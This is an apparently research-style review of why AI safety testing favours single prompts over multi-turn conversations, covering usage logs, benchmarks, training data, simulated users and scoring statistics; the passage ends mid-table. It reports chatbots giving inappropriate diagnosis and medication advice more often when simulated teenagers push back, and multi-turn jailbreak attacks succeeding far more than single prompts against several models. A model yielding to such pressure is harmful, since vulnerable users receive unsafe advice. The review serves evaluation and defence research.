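Bing Copilot is the best large example of everyday information seeking. Hicke and Tomlinson sampled 175,061 conversations in its English-language interface from April to September 2024. Simple factual lookups and more complex research together made up about 75% of tasks at the start of that period and 68% at the end. The conversations contained 796,838 messages from users and the chatbot, or about 2.3 turns each, counting a user message and its reply as one turn.

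Over those six months, the number of user messages per conversation rose by about half. Simple lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of tasks, and complex research rose from 12.7% to 19.2%. This is what we would expect if research takes more turns than looking up a fact, although other uses such as writing also grew. Most of the change came from new users who behaved differently from earlier ones, while individual users hardly changed their habits.

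Conversations in Search Arena were shorter. 77.6% had only one turn, coincidentally the same as the share of one-query sessions in the older web search logs. Another 3,288 conversations had two turns, 966 had three and 460 had four, which leaves about 680 with five or more. Follow-ups would make up 28% of all turns if those longest conversations all had exactly five turns, and about 35% if they averaged ten, so most turns were the first in their conversation.

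The setting may have kept these conversations short. Search Arena showed each user answers from two anonymous models side by side and invited them to vote for the better one, and some users presumably came to judge models and left after voting. Simple questions alone can't explain the short conversations, since only 19.3% of prompts asked for a plain fact, while others asked for recommendations, explanations or analysis. But Perplexity has no such voting, and its shared conversations are nearly as short, averaging 1.41 turns. Yan and colleagues classed 63.3% of user requests there as information seeking, compared with 34.2% on ChatGPT.

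Even medical conversations with chatbots can be brief. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a healthcare experiment in which patients sent a chatbot 1,192 messages over 956 visits. If every visit had at least one message, 236 messages were follow-ups, so at least three quarters of the visits had just one message. About two thirds of the messages concerned symptoms.

Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, applied the topics from the ChatGPT study to 37,845 Australian conversations in WildChat and calculated the average length for each topic. Conversations about tutoring and about health or self-care were longest, averaging 3.13 turns each, followed by those about relationships and personal reflection at 2.96. Translation averaged 1.35 turns and image creation 1.08. By the earlier formula, follow-ups make up about 68% of the turns in health conversations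 and 26% of those in translation conversations.

These averages are rough because a language model assigned the topics, and Ma and colleagues did not check its labels by hand on these conversations. Their data also run to July 2025, so automated prompts may have lowered the average for translation in particular. But the large gap between advice and translation fits the theories from library research. A person who wants a sentence translated can state the whole task at once, while someone asking about their health often cannot.

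Zhou and colleagues were right that people get a great deal of information over several turns, but "crucial" fits some kinds of information better than others. People often continue the conversation when they want advice or an explanation, but usually not when they want a fact from a search tool. The logs leave out some important services, including the AI answers in Google's search engine, where follow-up habits may be different.

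### What people do in follow-up messages

Jin and colleagues found that people rarely used follow-up messages to repair a bad answer. They paid 1,058 people to carry out everyday tasks of their own choosing with a chatbot, and sorted each message by its relation to earlier ones. Leaving out first requests, about three quarters of the messages extended or built on the earlier task, a sixth started something new, and only about 4% retried or revised an earlier request. If most follow-ups had been repairs, long conversations would have been a sign of poor models and might have become rarer as models improved. The participants had ten minutes for each task and knew that researchers were studying them, so they may have continued longer than they would have at home.

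Participants also wrote private notes about why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. In one example, a user asks for help preparing for a trip. The notes show that the user is anxious and has little experience travelling abroad. The chatbot gives a standard checklist that overlooks the conference they are going to. The user finds it generic but does not say so, and asks for a structured breakdown instead. Taylor would have recognized the gap between what the user needed and what they asked. Leading models had difficulty working out such thoughts from the conversation.

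*OnePred* (2026) reports that in multi-turn conversations, more than 40% of transitions between turns were to an application of what came before or to a different but related topic. Bates's account of searching would predict this kind of movement.

*The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) sets out a way to measure how requests grow. Let $D_t$ be the kinds of requirement that the user mentions in message $t$, and $S_{t-1}$ those already mentioned. A follow-up adds something new when

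$$D_t \setminus S_{t-1} \neq \varnothing,$$

that is, when it contains at least one kind of requirement that the earlier messages did not. In the warfarin case, the final message adds the back pain, while the warfarin is already in $S_{t-1}$.

One of the study's sources is PRISM, a public collection of conversations in which the researchers required participants to take several turns. Researchers can therefore use PRISM to study how requests develop once a conversation continues, but not to measure how often people choose to continue. In the study's other source, a set of commercial chatbot records, at least 38% of the usable conversations had more than one turn, close to the figure for WildChat.

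Users also question what they have read. Biswas and Lin examined 368,644 messages in which a user responded to a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of them, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. Only 1.33% of the answers contained a written-out web address, while 31.9% referred more vaguely to research, experts or some other outside authority. Some of the saved transcripts may have lost links that users saw. A language model sorted the users' messages, and one human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the checks and challenges it identified. The transcripts don't show how many of the other users checked the answer elsewhere.

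## Why datasets, training and incentives favoured the single prompt

The single prompt became the usual unit of safety testing, even though people often continue a conversation when they want advice and researchers were testing chatbots in dialogue before ChatGPT existed. MLCommons, a nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks, has published its reasons for testing one prompt and one reply. For most other benchmarks, we have to infer the reasons from what researchers built, reused and trained on.

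### A format older than chatbots

Early language models had no conversational turns to test because they only continued the text they received. A researcher could supply the start of a sentence and score the ending. Two of the five open datasets that developers reported most often in 2024, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, work this way. When chatbots arrived, testers could replace the partial sentence with a question or a request and keep the rest of the procedure.

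Other machine-learning tests have the same structure. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies of benchmarks, describes a typical test dataset as a set of inputs, each with its desired output. Photographs with labels fit this description, as do exam questions with answers. A conversation fits less well, because the second input depends on the model's first output.

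The order of events suggests that the older format influenced later tests, but not all of the history supports this inference. Researchers published dialogue tests in 2019 and 2021, so later researchers could have adopted a conversational format instead. The older format explains why the single prompt was easy to adopt, but not why researchers chose it over dialogue. Part of the reason may be that developers already compared general-purpose models on long lists of exam-style questions, and could run a list of harmful requests through the same software.

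Reuse then helped keep the single-prompt format going. More than half of the safety datasets that Röttger and colleagues counted for 2024 included items from older ones. This effect on the format is again an inference, because we don't know how many of the developers who reused items would have written conversations if they had started from scratch.

Researchers can now use language models to expand single-turn prompts into conversations. *SaFeR-Steer* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this to produce 3,227 test conversations, averaging 6.34 turns. Four of the five parts of its benchmark began as existing single-turn benchmarks. The reuse of older prompts is therefore a weaker explanation for new single-turn datasets than it was for those of 2023.

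### What MLCommons says about AILuminate

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest explanation from benchmark makers of why they test single prompts. The benchmark covers 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm, privacy and specialized advice. According to MLCommons, it has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for the official test in each language. The tester sends each prompt on its own and scores the reply.

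Ghosh and colleagues write that single-turn testing "allows precise assessment of immediate safety concerns". They say it leaves out hazards that emerge through extended dialogue, risks that depend on context, and the cumulative effects of repeated interaction. They reserve multi-turn conversations for future versions.

Ghosh and colleagues don't explain where the precision comes from, but it may come from their judge, a group of models, some of which MLCommons trained specially for this benchmark. They consider such training easy because the task is narrow and they know the full range of prompts in advance. In a live conversation, they would know only the opening message in advance. Even so, the judge's mistakes were the largest source of error they observed, and the resulting uncertainty can span more than one grade.

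Ghosh and colleagues also considered using prompts from real people who did not know they were taking part in a test. They call this "almost impossible", given users' privacy and the nature of the prompts. MLCommons instead hired three companies to supply prompts, spread evenly across the hazards and several types of user.

Privacy is a good reason to hire writers instead of using real conversations, but hired writers can also write follow-ups. Privacy therefore explains the lack of natural prompts in AILuminate much better than the lack of follow-ups. Some real conversations can still be used with consent, as in WildChat, whose users agreed to share theirs. But consent only partly solves the problem for a safety benchmark, because someone who knows that researchers will keep the transcript may be less willing to ask about self-harm or a crime.

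MLCommons explains that because AILuminate tests only one turn, it can cover only hazards in the content of a reply, and excludes those that need a longer context or repeated interaction. The warfarin case would be outside its scope because the danger depends on the history, and also because Ghosh and colleagues exclude inaccurate medical advice.

MLCommons later built a jailbreak benchmark on top of AILuminate, with the same hazards and grading method. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) adopt the single-turn setting of the earlier benchmarks. They say they intentionally excluded multi-turn manipulation to keep the tests controlled and reproducible, and they leave it for later work. MLCommons lists the restriction to single turns as a limitation in its FAQ for the benchmark. Keeping the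 format also had a practical reason, because the benchmark measures how far a model's score falls from its single-turn AILuminate baseline.

MLCommons had apparently not released the promised multi-turn version of AILuminate by late 2026. In June, the benchmark's page still described it as supporting only single-turn conversations. The working group's page, *AI Risk & Reliability*, listed four workstreams in May: agents, multimodal systems (which handle images or sound as well as text), security, and scaling and analytics. In September, the menu on MLCommons' home page, *Better AI for Everyone*, had AILuminate entries for safety, jailbreaks, agents and multimodal systems, but none for multi-turn chat. MLCommons could still have been working on a multi-turn version under another heading, and tests of agents may include some conversation.

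Other kinds of test may have seemed more urgent. In a draft of its benchmark for agents, MLCommons (2026) plans to add tasks in a "market-centered" order, with priority for systems close to real use. That rule applies only to agents. If MLCommons sets its wider priorities the same way, demand for agent tests could explain the delay, but this is conjecture.

### Single prompts in the training data

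After a model has learned to continue text, developers train it further on examples of good replies. This stage, called post-training, turns it into a chatbot that follows instructions and refuses some requests. Most leading developers keep their post-training data private, so we know about such data mainly from open datasets.

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing It in Post*, compared two large post-training datasets, Tulu and SmolTalk. Tulu has about 940,000 examples, of which 95% are single-turn. Its creators wanted to improve reasoning across many subjects, and more than a third of the examples are mathematical. About a quarter involve looking for information, but few of those have a second turn. SmolTalk has about 1.1 million examples, of which 70% are multi-turn, because its creators wanted small models that could hold rich conversations. The amount of dialogue in a training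 set therefore depends on what its creators want the model to do.

Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues reported in *TURNWISE* (March 2026) that open training recipes generally consist mainly of single-turn data. To find out how much this matters, they asked models the same question twice, once alone and once after up to seven earlier questions on related topics. The final question made sense by itself, so a model could safely ignore the history. A judge then chose the better of the two replies.

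If the history made no difference, the reply from the conversation would win half the time. It won 40.2% of comparisons for GPT-5 Chat, 47.6% for GPT-5.2 and 34.0% for Olmo 3.1 32B, a model with open training data. Of the ten models, only Qwen 3 8B exceeded 50%.

Graf and colleagues then trained a smaller Olmo model on 10,000 artificial conversations. To make each one, they used an existing prompt as the final message and had GPT-4.1 write earlier messages that either rephrased the prompt or asked about something related. The table gives the model's scores before and after this training.

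| What the test measures | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replies in conversation, against the model's own single-turn replies | 30.1 | 42.9 |
| Replies in conversation, against GPT-4's single-turn replies | 10.0 | 24.1 |
| Replies to the same questions asked alone, against GPT-4's | 23.9 | 25.1 |
| Following precise instructions, single-turn | 81.3 | 76.7 |
| General knowledge, single-turn | 66.7 | 61.4 |

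The model became much better in conversation, but its replies to the same questions asked alone hardly changed. A developer who looked only at the three single-turn scores would have seen one small gain and two losses, and might well have decided to leave the conversations out.

The losses are avoidable. Graf and colleagues suspect that this kind of training depends heavily on the quality of the artificial replies. They also added 20,000 conversations to preference tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. The first score in the table rose from 35.0 to 44.2, while instruction following and general knowledge barely changed. All of these tests measured the quality of replies, not their safety.

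### Safety training on single prompts

In April 2026, Hu and colleagues tested safety directly, using small models that process images as well as text. They took a version of Qwen2.5-VL with three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and trained copies of it on published single-turn safety data. Two of the copies scored about 73% for safety on single prompts, but only 27% and 24% in conversations.

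Hu and colleagues describe this as a collapse, but the two tests have different pass marks. A reply to a single prompt must get the judge's top safety score of 3, while the replies in a conversation need only average at least 2.8. The original model, without the extra safety training, also fell from 48% to 13%. The training roughly doubled its score in conversation, so some of what the copies learned from single prompts carried over.

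Another experiment by Hu and colleagues is a fairer comparison, because it changes the training data and keeps the test the same. The original model passed 12.6% of conversations. It passed 21.8% after training on single-turn examples and 41.6% after training on multi-turn examples. They then added reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out replies and learns from their scores. This lowered the single-turn model's pass rate to 17.1% and raised the multi-turn model's to 55.5%.

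The gap may be partly due to the test, since Hu and colleagues created the test conversations and the multi-turn training data with similar methods. On SafeMT, a benchmark from other researchers, their fully trained model scored 67.0% for safety, compared with 42.3% for the original model. This result supports their method as a whole but doesn't separate the effect of multi-turn data from that of their other changes. They also tested only small models from one family and relied on an automatic judge.

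### How training and testing reinforce each other

Suppose a developer trains and tests a model only on single prompts. When the score improves, the training appears to have worked and the test appears to be sufficient, so the developer sees no reason to add conversations to either. The developer chooses training data that lowers $\alpha$, the rate of unsafe replies to single prompts. The rate of unsafe conversations, $\beta$, falls only to the extent that it happens to move with $\alpha$.

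Hu and colleagues' results for their larger, seven-billion-parameter model show how this could mislead someone. They compared copies of the model trained with six published methods that use single-turn data.

| Safety training | Safety on single prompts (%) | Safety in conversations (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None added | 56.2 | 24.7 |
| TIS | 82.5 | 36.7 |
| SPA-VL | 77.1 | 37.3 |
| SaFeR-VLM | 74.5 | 55.2 |
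| MMDPO | 67.9 | 26.5 |
| GRLHF-V | 54.5 | 19.5 |
| SafeRLHF-V | 45.3 | 17.7 |

Someone choosing by the single-prompt score would pick TIS and reject SaFeR-VLM, which was much safer in conversation. The different pass marks matter less here because we are comparing the order of the methods within each column. The same three methods came last on both tests, so the single-prompt score was useful for ruling those out, but not for choosing among the other three. Six methods are too few to establish a general pattern, but they do show that the best method on one test can be far from the best on the other.

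Researchers also use single-question tests to help select general training data. Djuhera and colleagues made a smaller dataset from the highest-rated examples in Tulu and SmolTalk, and checked the results on 14 benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and programming. None of the benchmarks tests a conversation, so the comparison could not show whether SmolTalk's many conversations made a model better at conversation.

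This loop is an inference from separate pieces of evidence. Researchers have documented single-turn training data, single-turn tests and the poor transfer between them, but nobody in these studies followed a developer through the whole cycle. The inference is also better supported for open research than for the leading companies, whose training data we can't inspect. Anthropic runs multi-turn safety tests before release, so it has a way to notice when a model is safe only on single prompts.

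### Cheap scores and simple grades

Commercial incentives may have favoured single prompts too. Eriksson and colleagues write that benchmarks are central to the release and marketing of AI tools. Developers often see them as cheap and quick, and may run them repeatedly while training a model. Eriksson and colleagues also cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well on a single reasoning benchmark.

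MLCommons designed AILuminate's grades for people who have to make a decision. Ghosh and colleagues wanted a single overall grade that would help someone without technical training decide whether to release, buy or permit a system. They start from $S$, the percentage of replies that break the benchmark's rules, and divide it by the percentage for a reference system:

$$S^* = \frac{S_{\text{model}}}{S_{\text{reference}}}$$

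A ratio of 0.5 or less earns "Very Good", and a ratio of 3 or more earns "Poor". The top grade, "Excellent", instead requires that no more than 0.1% of replies break the rules, which is 12 out of 12,000.

The ratio is easy to interpret when both systems answer the same prompts. If a simulated user reacted to each reply, the two systems would receive different follow-ups, which could explain some of the difference in their scores. Testing would also be more expensive, because turning 12,000 prompts into five-turn conversations would require 60,000 replies from the tested model and 48,000 follow-up messages from the simulated user, before any judging.

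A simple grade is also repeated more widely than the description of its limits. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field, includes AILuminate among its main findings on responsible AI and reports that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings "under standard use". The phrase distinguishes these results from those under jailbreak attacks, but a reader could easily take it to include ordinary conversations, which AILuminate does not test.

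None of this is direct evidence that anyone chose single prompts to get convenient scores. Eriksson and colleagues criticize a "one-time testing logic" that neglects how models interact with people, but the incentives they describe apply to all benchmarks. MultiChallenge, a conversation benchmark, also produces a simple score. If incentives did favour the single prompt, it was probably mainly because single-prompt tests cost less and are easier to reproduce. Maple and colleagues give reproducibility as a reason for their choice, but the role of cost is conjecture.

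## Why conversations are hard to test and score

Conversations are harder to test well than single prompts, even for researchers who have plenty of money and no attachment to single-turn tests. Designers of a multi-turn test have to choose which conversations to run, find someone or something to play the user, decide which replies to score, and work out how much they can conclude from the scores.

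### Too many possible conversations

Suppose a user has $b$ plausible messages to choose from at each turn. A conversation of $T$ turns can then go $b^T$ ways. With ten possible messages per turn, there are 100,000 possible five-turn conversations and ten billion possible ten-turn conversations. The real number is higher, because a chatbot can also answer the same message in different ways. A tester who runs 1,000 five-turn conversations therefore covers at most 1% of the possible ones.

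Pollsters can learn a lot about a country from only a thousand people if they choose them more or less at random. Testers can't sample conversations this way because nobody has a list of plausible conversations and their probabilities, so they mostly run the ones they think of. Even a random sample can easily miss rare failures. If one conversation in 10,000 goes badly wrong, a random sample of 1,000 will miss the failure about 90% of the time.

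One remedy is to vary the user's behaviour only where it probably matters most. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this for mental health conversations between chatbots and simulated teenagers, using 106 scenarios written by clinicians. When a conversation reached a chosen point, the researchers copied it and continued each copy with a different reply from the teenager. If the chatbot offered outside help, the teenager accepted it in one copy and declined it in another. If the chatbot refused a request, the teenager went along with the refusal, rephrased the request or applied emotional pressure. In the warfarin case, the conversation could usefully be copied just after the chatbot asks about other medicines. One user might name the warfarin, another might mention "something for my heart", and a third might ignore the question.

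The copies are identical until the user's reply, so any consistent difference afterwards must come from that reply. Chatbots broke the limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse 10 to 12 percentage points more often when teenagers pushed back, which a test with only cooperative teenagers would have missed. This increase occurred in more than 80% of the chatbots when they had no instruction about the user's age.

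The method still covers only nine kinds of reply, which the researchers chose in advance. It also works only if the chatbot reaches the branching point. If a chatbot never refuses, the teenager has no refusal to push back against, so the comparison leaves out some of the worst conversations.

### When the script stops fitting

A fixed transcript is easy to repeat, but it contains earlier replies that the tested model never wrote. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) partly solved this by keeping only the user's messages fixed. The tested model writes every reply, so it has to continue from its own earlier answers. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user messages for the benchmark's 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, 419 of which are multi-turn.

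The next scripted message may make little sense after the model's reply. For example, a model might ask whether the user is alone, and the script might continue as if the model had asked about work. Rein and colleagues checked 18 of the conversations with four models and required at least 90% of the transitions to be plausible. The benchmark passed, but nearly all its multi-turn conversations have just three turns and so only two transitions. If each transition had an independent 90% chance of being plausible, 81% of three-turn conversations would make sense throughout, compared with 39% of ten-turn conversations. A script also can't test how a model handles a user who becomes more distressed because of the model's replies.

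### Simulated users make the job too easy

Simulated users react to each reply, so the conversation usually stays coherent, but they often don't behave like people who need something from a chatbot.

*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compared real and simulated customers of Nubank, a digital bank, talking to its card-delivery chatbot. Real customers wrote a median of 19 words per conversation, while simulated customers wrote 111. The simulated conversations also had twice as many turns. The simulator stopped after eight user messages, and a quarter of its conversations reached that limit, so the gap might otherwise have been wider.

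General-purpose chatbots show a similar pattern. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) took 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M and gave the same tasks to seven simulators. Six were ordinary chat models instructed to act as users. They wrote far more than the real users, disclosed more about themselves and gave more positive feedback. The seventh, UserLM, was trained on real users' messages. It wrote less than the real users and had a much narrower vocabulary.

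Testers can't simply correct for wordiness in simulated conversations, because these aren't always longer than real ones. *SIM-UT* (2026), a study of medical triage chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India, reports that real conversations were longer and more varied than simulated ones.

For safety testing, the extra disclosure is probably worse than the extra words. A simulated patient who mentions warfarin in every message removes the difficulty the test should measure. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks, then repeated the tasks with 31 simulators. The same customer-service agent succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people, who gave less information at once and complained more.

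| Study | Measure | Real people | Simulated users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alcobaça and colleagues | Median words per conversation | 19 | 111 |
| Alcobaça and colleagues | Median user messages per conversation | 3 | 6 |
| Liu and colleagues | Average words per conversation | 150 | 309 to 2,102 (UserLM: 90) |
| Zhou, Sun and colleagues | Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Zhou, Sun and colleagues | Tasks the agent completed | 63.6% | Up to 77.8% |

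The choice of simulator can also change the result. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the agent the same and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent completed 67.0% of shopping tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Someone who upgraded the simulator between two tests could easily mistake the higher score for an improvement in the agent.

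Seshadri and colleagues also compared simulated customers with American participants at each level of task difficulty. The agent's success rate with simulated customers differed by an average of 11.7 percentage points from its rate with speakers of Standard American English, and by an average of 20.3 points from its rate with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A simulator that is tolerable on average can therefore be a poor substitute for some of the people a safety test should protect.

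### Live participants

Real people avoid these problems, but they cost much more. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid 107 people to hold 909 conversations with chatbots about mathematics problems or documents they wanted to write. The conversations averaged more than 20 minutes and cost around $10,000 in total, or $11 each. Simulated users cost less than 3% as much.

Results also depend on which people take part. Dou and colleagues compared pairs of participants who had used the same chatbot to write about the same topic. In 42% of the pairs, the two participants' ratings of the conversation differed by more than one point on a ten-point scale. In about a third of the 34 mathematics pairs, one person reached the right answer and the other did not. A researcher who repeats a study with new participants may therefore get a different result even if the chatbot hasn't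 changed. But a safety test should capture some of this variation, since a chatbot may be safe with one user and unsafe with another.

Ethics limits live testing further. A researcher can't responsibly put suicidal teenagers in front of a chatbot to see whether it makes them worse. For this reason, Ibrahim and colleagues see simulation as promising for vulnerable groups, though they want more research on how well it represents different users. Researchers therefore have the fewest real conversations to check simulators against in the areas where they need simulators most. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) uses 30 simulated users with different psychiatric vulnerabilities and aims, and describes them as approximations that nobody has calibrated against real patients.

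### How to check a simulator

Giving the simulator better instructions has had mixed results. When Dou and colleagues added a profile of each user's knowledge, preferences and writing habits, the correlation between simulated and human ratings of the chatbots rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for mathematics and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing. But they extracted each profile from the real conversation that the simulator was supposed to imitate, and a new product has no such conversations yet. In a small trial, Zhou, Sun and colleagues told a simulator to avoid the faults they had found. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

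Many researchers check simulators by asking people whether the conversations look real. *HAICOSYSTEM* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found the simulated users believable in 92% of 100 sampled conversations, but did not compare them with real ones. *VERA-MH*, a mental-health test, had clinicians rate realism, but its 2026 paper cautions that they had no clear standard for comparison. Clinicians know how patients talk in therapy, but people are usually much more direct with a chatbot.

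Believability is also a weak test because someone reading one conversation at a time can't see how simulated customers differ from real ones as a group. Seven Nubank experts took 15 of 50 simulated conversations for real ones, even though simulated customers typically wrote nearly six times as much as real customers. Any one talkative customer is believable, but more than three quarters of the simulated customers wrote over 50 words, compared with 11% of the real ones.

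A more useful test of a simulator is whether it leads to the same conclusion as real users. Alcobaça and colleagues ranked four versions of the Nubank chatbot by how often they failed. Simulated and real conversations agreed on the best and worst versions but swapped the middle two. The failure rates were less reliable. The worst version's rate was 55.6% in simulation and 43.7% with real customers. Four versions are very few, and two of the researchers work for the company that makes the simulator. Still, this simulator seems better suited to choosing between versions than to estimating how often customers will have a bad experience.

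Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare many models, repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people, and reporting whether the models rank the same way. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, validating their simulation with an experiment on 1,101 people. This approach works less well for rare or dangerous failures, because a small human sample will probably contain none of them.

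### Last reply, any reply or whole conversation

Suppose a chatbot warns the warfarin user about ibuprofen at turn two and recommends ibuprofen at turn six. A judge who reads only the last reply will fail it, but another judge might give credit for a warning anywhere in the conversation. If a second chatbot recommends ibuprofen at turn five and corrects itself at turn six, the judge who reads only the last reply will pass it, although the user may already have taken a tablet.

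In DistressBench, by Rein and colleagues, each conversation has its own checklist, averaging about ten criteria, such as whether the reply gives a crisis line's number. Clinicians weighted the criteria by importance, and a model's score is the weighted share of criteria that its last reply meets. Three judge models vote on each criterion. The best of 25 models scored 88.4% and the median model 71.4%. Most failures were omissions. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognized the crisis, it left out at least one recommended step towards help.

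To check the judges, three clinicians independently marked replies to 75 of the conversations. They agreed fairly well about final replies, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64. This statistic measures agreement among several raters after allowing for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is how often pairs of raters agree, and $P_e$ is how often they would agree if they assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The clinicians agreed on 83.4% of the final-reply judgments and would have agreed on about 54% by chance, so $\kappa = (0.834-0.54)/(1-0.54) \approx 0.64$.

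To find out when conversations went wrong, Rein and colleagues also asked the same clinicians to label 492 individual replies as safe, ambiguous or unsafe, and to judge whether each was fit to send. Agreement was close to chance, with a kappa of about 0.03 for safety and 0.05 for fitness to send. The researchers withdrew their turn-by-turn analysis because labels this inconsistent could not show where a model had started to fail. The DistressBench results therefore don't show why models scored 68.5% on multi-turn conversations and 74.2% on single-turn ones. The replies may have become worse over several turns, but the multi-turn cases may also have been harder or had stricter checklists.

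### What the low kappa means

Experts may be unable to judge a reply in the middle of a conversation, but the result has two other possible explanations.

Kappa can be very low when nearly every item gets the same label, even when raters usually agree. In DistressBench, only about 5% of replies met the final-reply criteria for disclaimers, such as stating that the chatbot is not a clinician. The clinicians agreed on 92.8% of these judgments, but chance alone would have produced about 90% agreement, so kappa was only 0.27. The same could have happened with the turn labels. If 95% of them had been "safe" and the rest "unsafe", clinicians who agreed 90.8% of the time would still have had a kappa of about 0.03. Rein and colleagues report only kappa for the withdrawn labels, so the clinicians may have disagreed much less than a reader would assume from a kappa of 0.03.

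Clinicians also answered different questions, checking the final reply against specific criteria written for that conversation but giving a general verdict on the safety of individual turns. Even among the final-reply criteria, they agreed more when they could look for particular content. They agreed on 89.5% of judgments about crisis resources but only 75.1% of those about whether the reply had recognized the user's distress. The guidelines didn't specify whether the reply had to name the distress or could simply act on it.

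A future test could therefore give clinicians a specific checklist for each turn. That would be much more work. With simulated users, clinicians also could not write all the checklists in advance, because they would not know what the user would say.

### Credit for earlier replies

Rein and colleagues next tried counting a criterion as met if any reply in the conversation met it. For criteria about avoiding harmful content, every reply had to comply. On 1,500 judgments from 41 multi-turn conversations, the judges' agreement with the clinicians fell from a kappa of 0.810 to 0.612. The new rule changed 202 verdicts, 193 of them from "not met" to "met".

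The clinicians had instructions to grade the last reply, so judges who followed a different rule were bound to agree with them less. The comparison is therefore not strong support for scoring only the last reply. Rein and colleagues point out this limitation and treat the comparison as a check that the judges applied the rule correctly.

The researchers' main argument for scoring only the final reply is that it is what the user receives, but the user received the earlier replies too. The researchers examined 200 conversations in which a model had recognized the crisis but missed a recommended step. In 21% of the multi-turn conversations, the model had offered a route to human help earlier and left it out of the final reply. A crisis number given two messages earlier is still in the conversation, though a person in distress may not scroll back to it.

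The best rule for scoring a conversation probably depends on the criterion. One dangerous instruction can do harm wherever it appears, so a test for dangerous instructions should score every reply. The last reply matters more when the test is whether the user gets help they need now. A judge looking for a gradual pattern, such as growing flattery, has to read the whole conversation.

In HAICOSYSTEM, a judge model receives a list of safe and risky outcomes for each of 132 scenarios and decides whether the conversation as a whole was risky. On a sample of 100 conversations, it identified risks with 90% accuracy when checked against expert judgments. But a single verdict doesn't show where the problem began. DistressBench also has a separate set of 20 long conversations, each labeled as a whole, in which people spent about 40 turns trying to make one model misbehave. Eighteen of them contained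 at least one violation, but the labels don't show at which turn the model failed.

### Five turns are not five observations

Replies in the same conversation tend to resemble each other. A chatbot that has overlooked the warfarin once will probably overlook it again, so the second failure adds little information. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues collected 4,800 replies from each model they tested, but these came from 960 five-turn conversations, and a behaviour in one turn made similar behaviour more likely in the next. The conversations weren't fully independent either, because the researchers had adapted each of 120 opening prompts to eight scenarios.

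Statisticians have a standard approximation for this problem. If $N$ replies come from conversations of $T$ turns, and $\rho$ is the correlation between replies in the same conversation, they are worth about

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(T-1)\rho}$$

independent replies. Suppose a tester can afford 1,000 replies, and 10% of them are unsafe. The table uses an invented correlation of 0.5 to show how precisely each design would measure its failure rate.

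| Design | Independent observations | 95% margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 single prompts | 1,000 | ±1.9 points |
| 200 five-turn conversations, every reply scored | 333 | ±3.2 points |
| 200 five-turn conversations, last reply scored | 200 | ±4.2 points |

To match the precision of the single prompts while scoring every reply, the tester would need 600 conversations, or 3,000 replies. Longer conversations also require more computation because the model has to process the earlier turns for each reply. Over five turns, it processes ten earlier turns in total (none for the first reply, one for the second, and so on). Over 20 turns, it processes 190. Software can avoid some of this work by storing earlier results, but simulated users and judges also have to process the growing conversation.

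Testers can at least calculate the uncertainty correctly. Alcobaça and colleagues used a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the existing data and recalculates the result. They drew whole conversations, so all the scores from a conversation stayed together. Rein and colleagues resampled whole test cases in the same way. They could confidently separate only 11 of the 24 pairs of neighbouring models in their ranking, so they grouped the 25 models into 12 bands.

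The bootstrap gives a realistic margin of error but doesn't reduce it. Adding new scenarios usually reduces it more than adding turns to old ones. Matched conversations like those in SAFE-Teen can also reduce it, because differences between scenarios largely cancel out when two copies of a conversation share the same history. They give a more precise estimate of how much pushing back changes a chatbot's behaviour, but not of how often the chatbot is unsafe in ordinary use.

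## Whether single-turn scores predict multi-turn behaviour

Studies that tested the same models on single prompts and in conversation suggest that single-turn scores are a rough guide to how models will rank on safety in conversation, but a poor guide to how often each model will fail. If the scores reliably predicted behaviour in conversation, researchers could avoid most of the difficulties of testing conversations.

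### Cisco's test of 15 models

In *Proprietary Problems*, Cisco researchers Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models, which customers can use but not download. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts designed to get a harmful answer, and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks (about 466 per model) in which the attacker could react to the model's replies. Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks.

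The two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of the models. The table shows these eight and Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest single-prompt rate.

| Model | Success rate, single prompts (%) | Success rate, multi-turn attacks (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19 | 11.16 |
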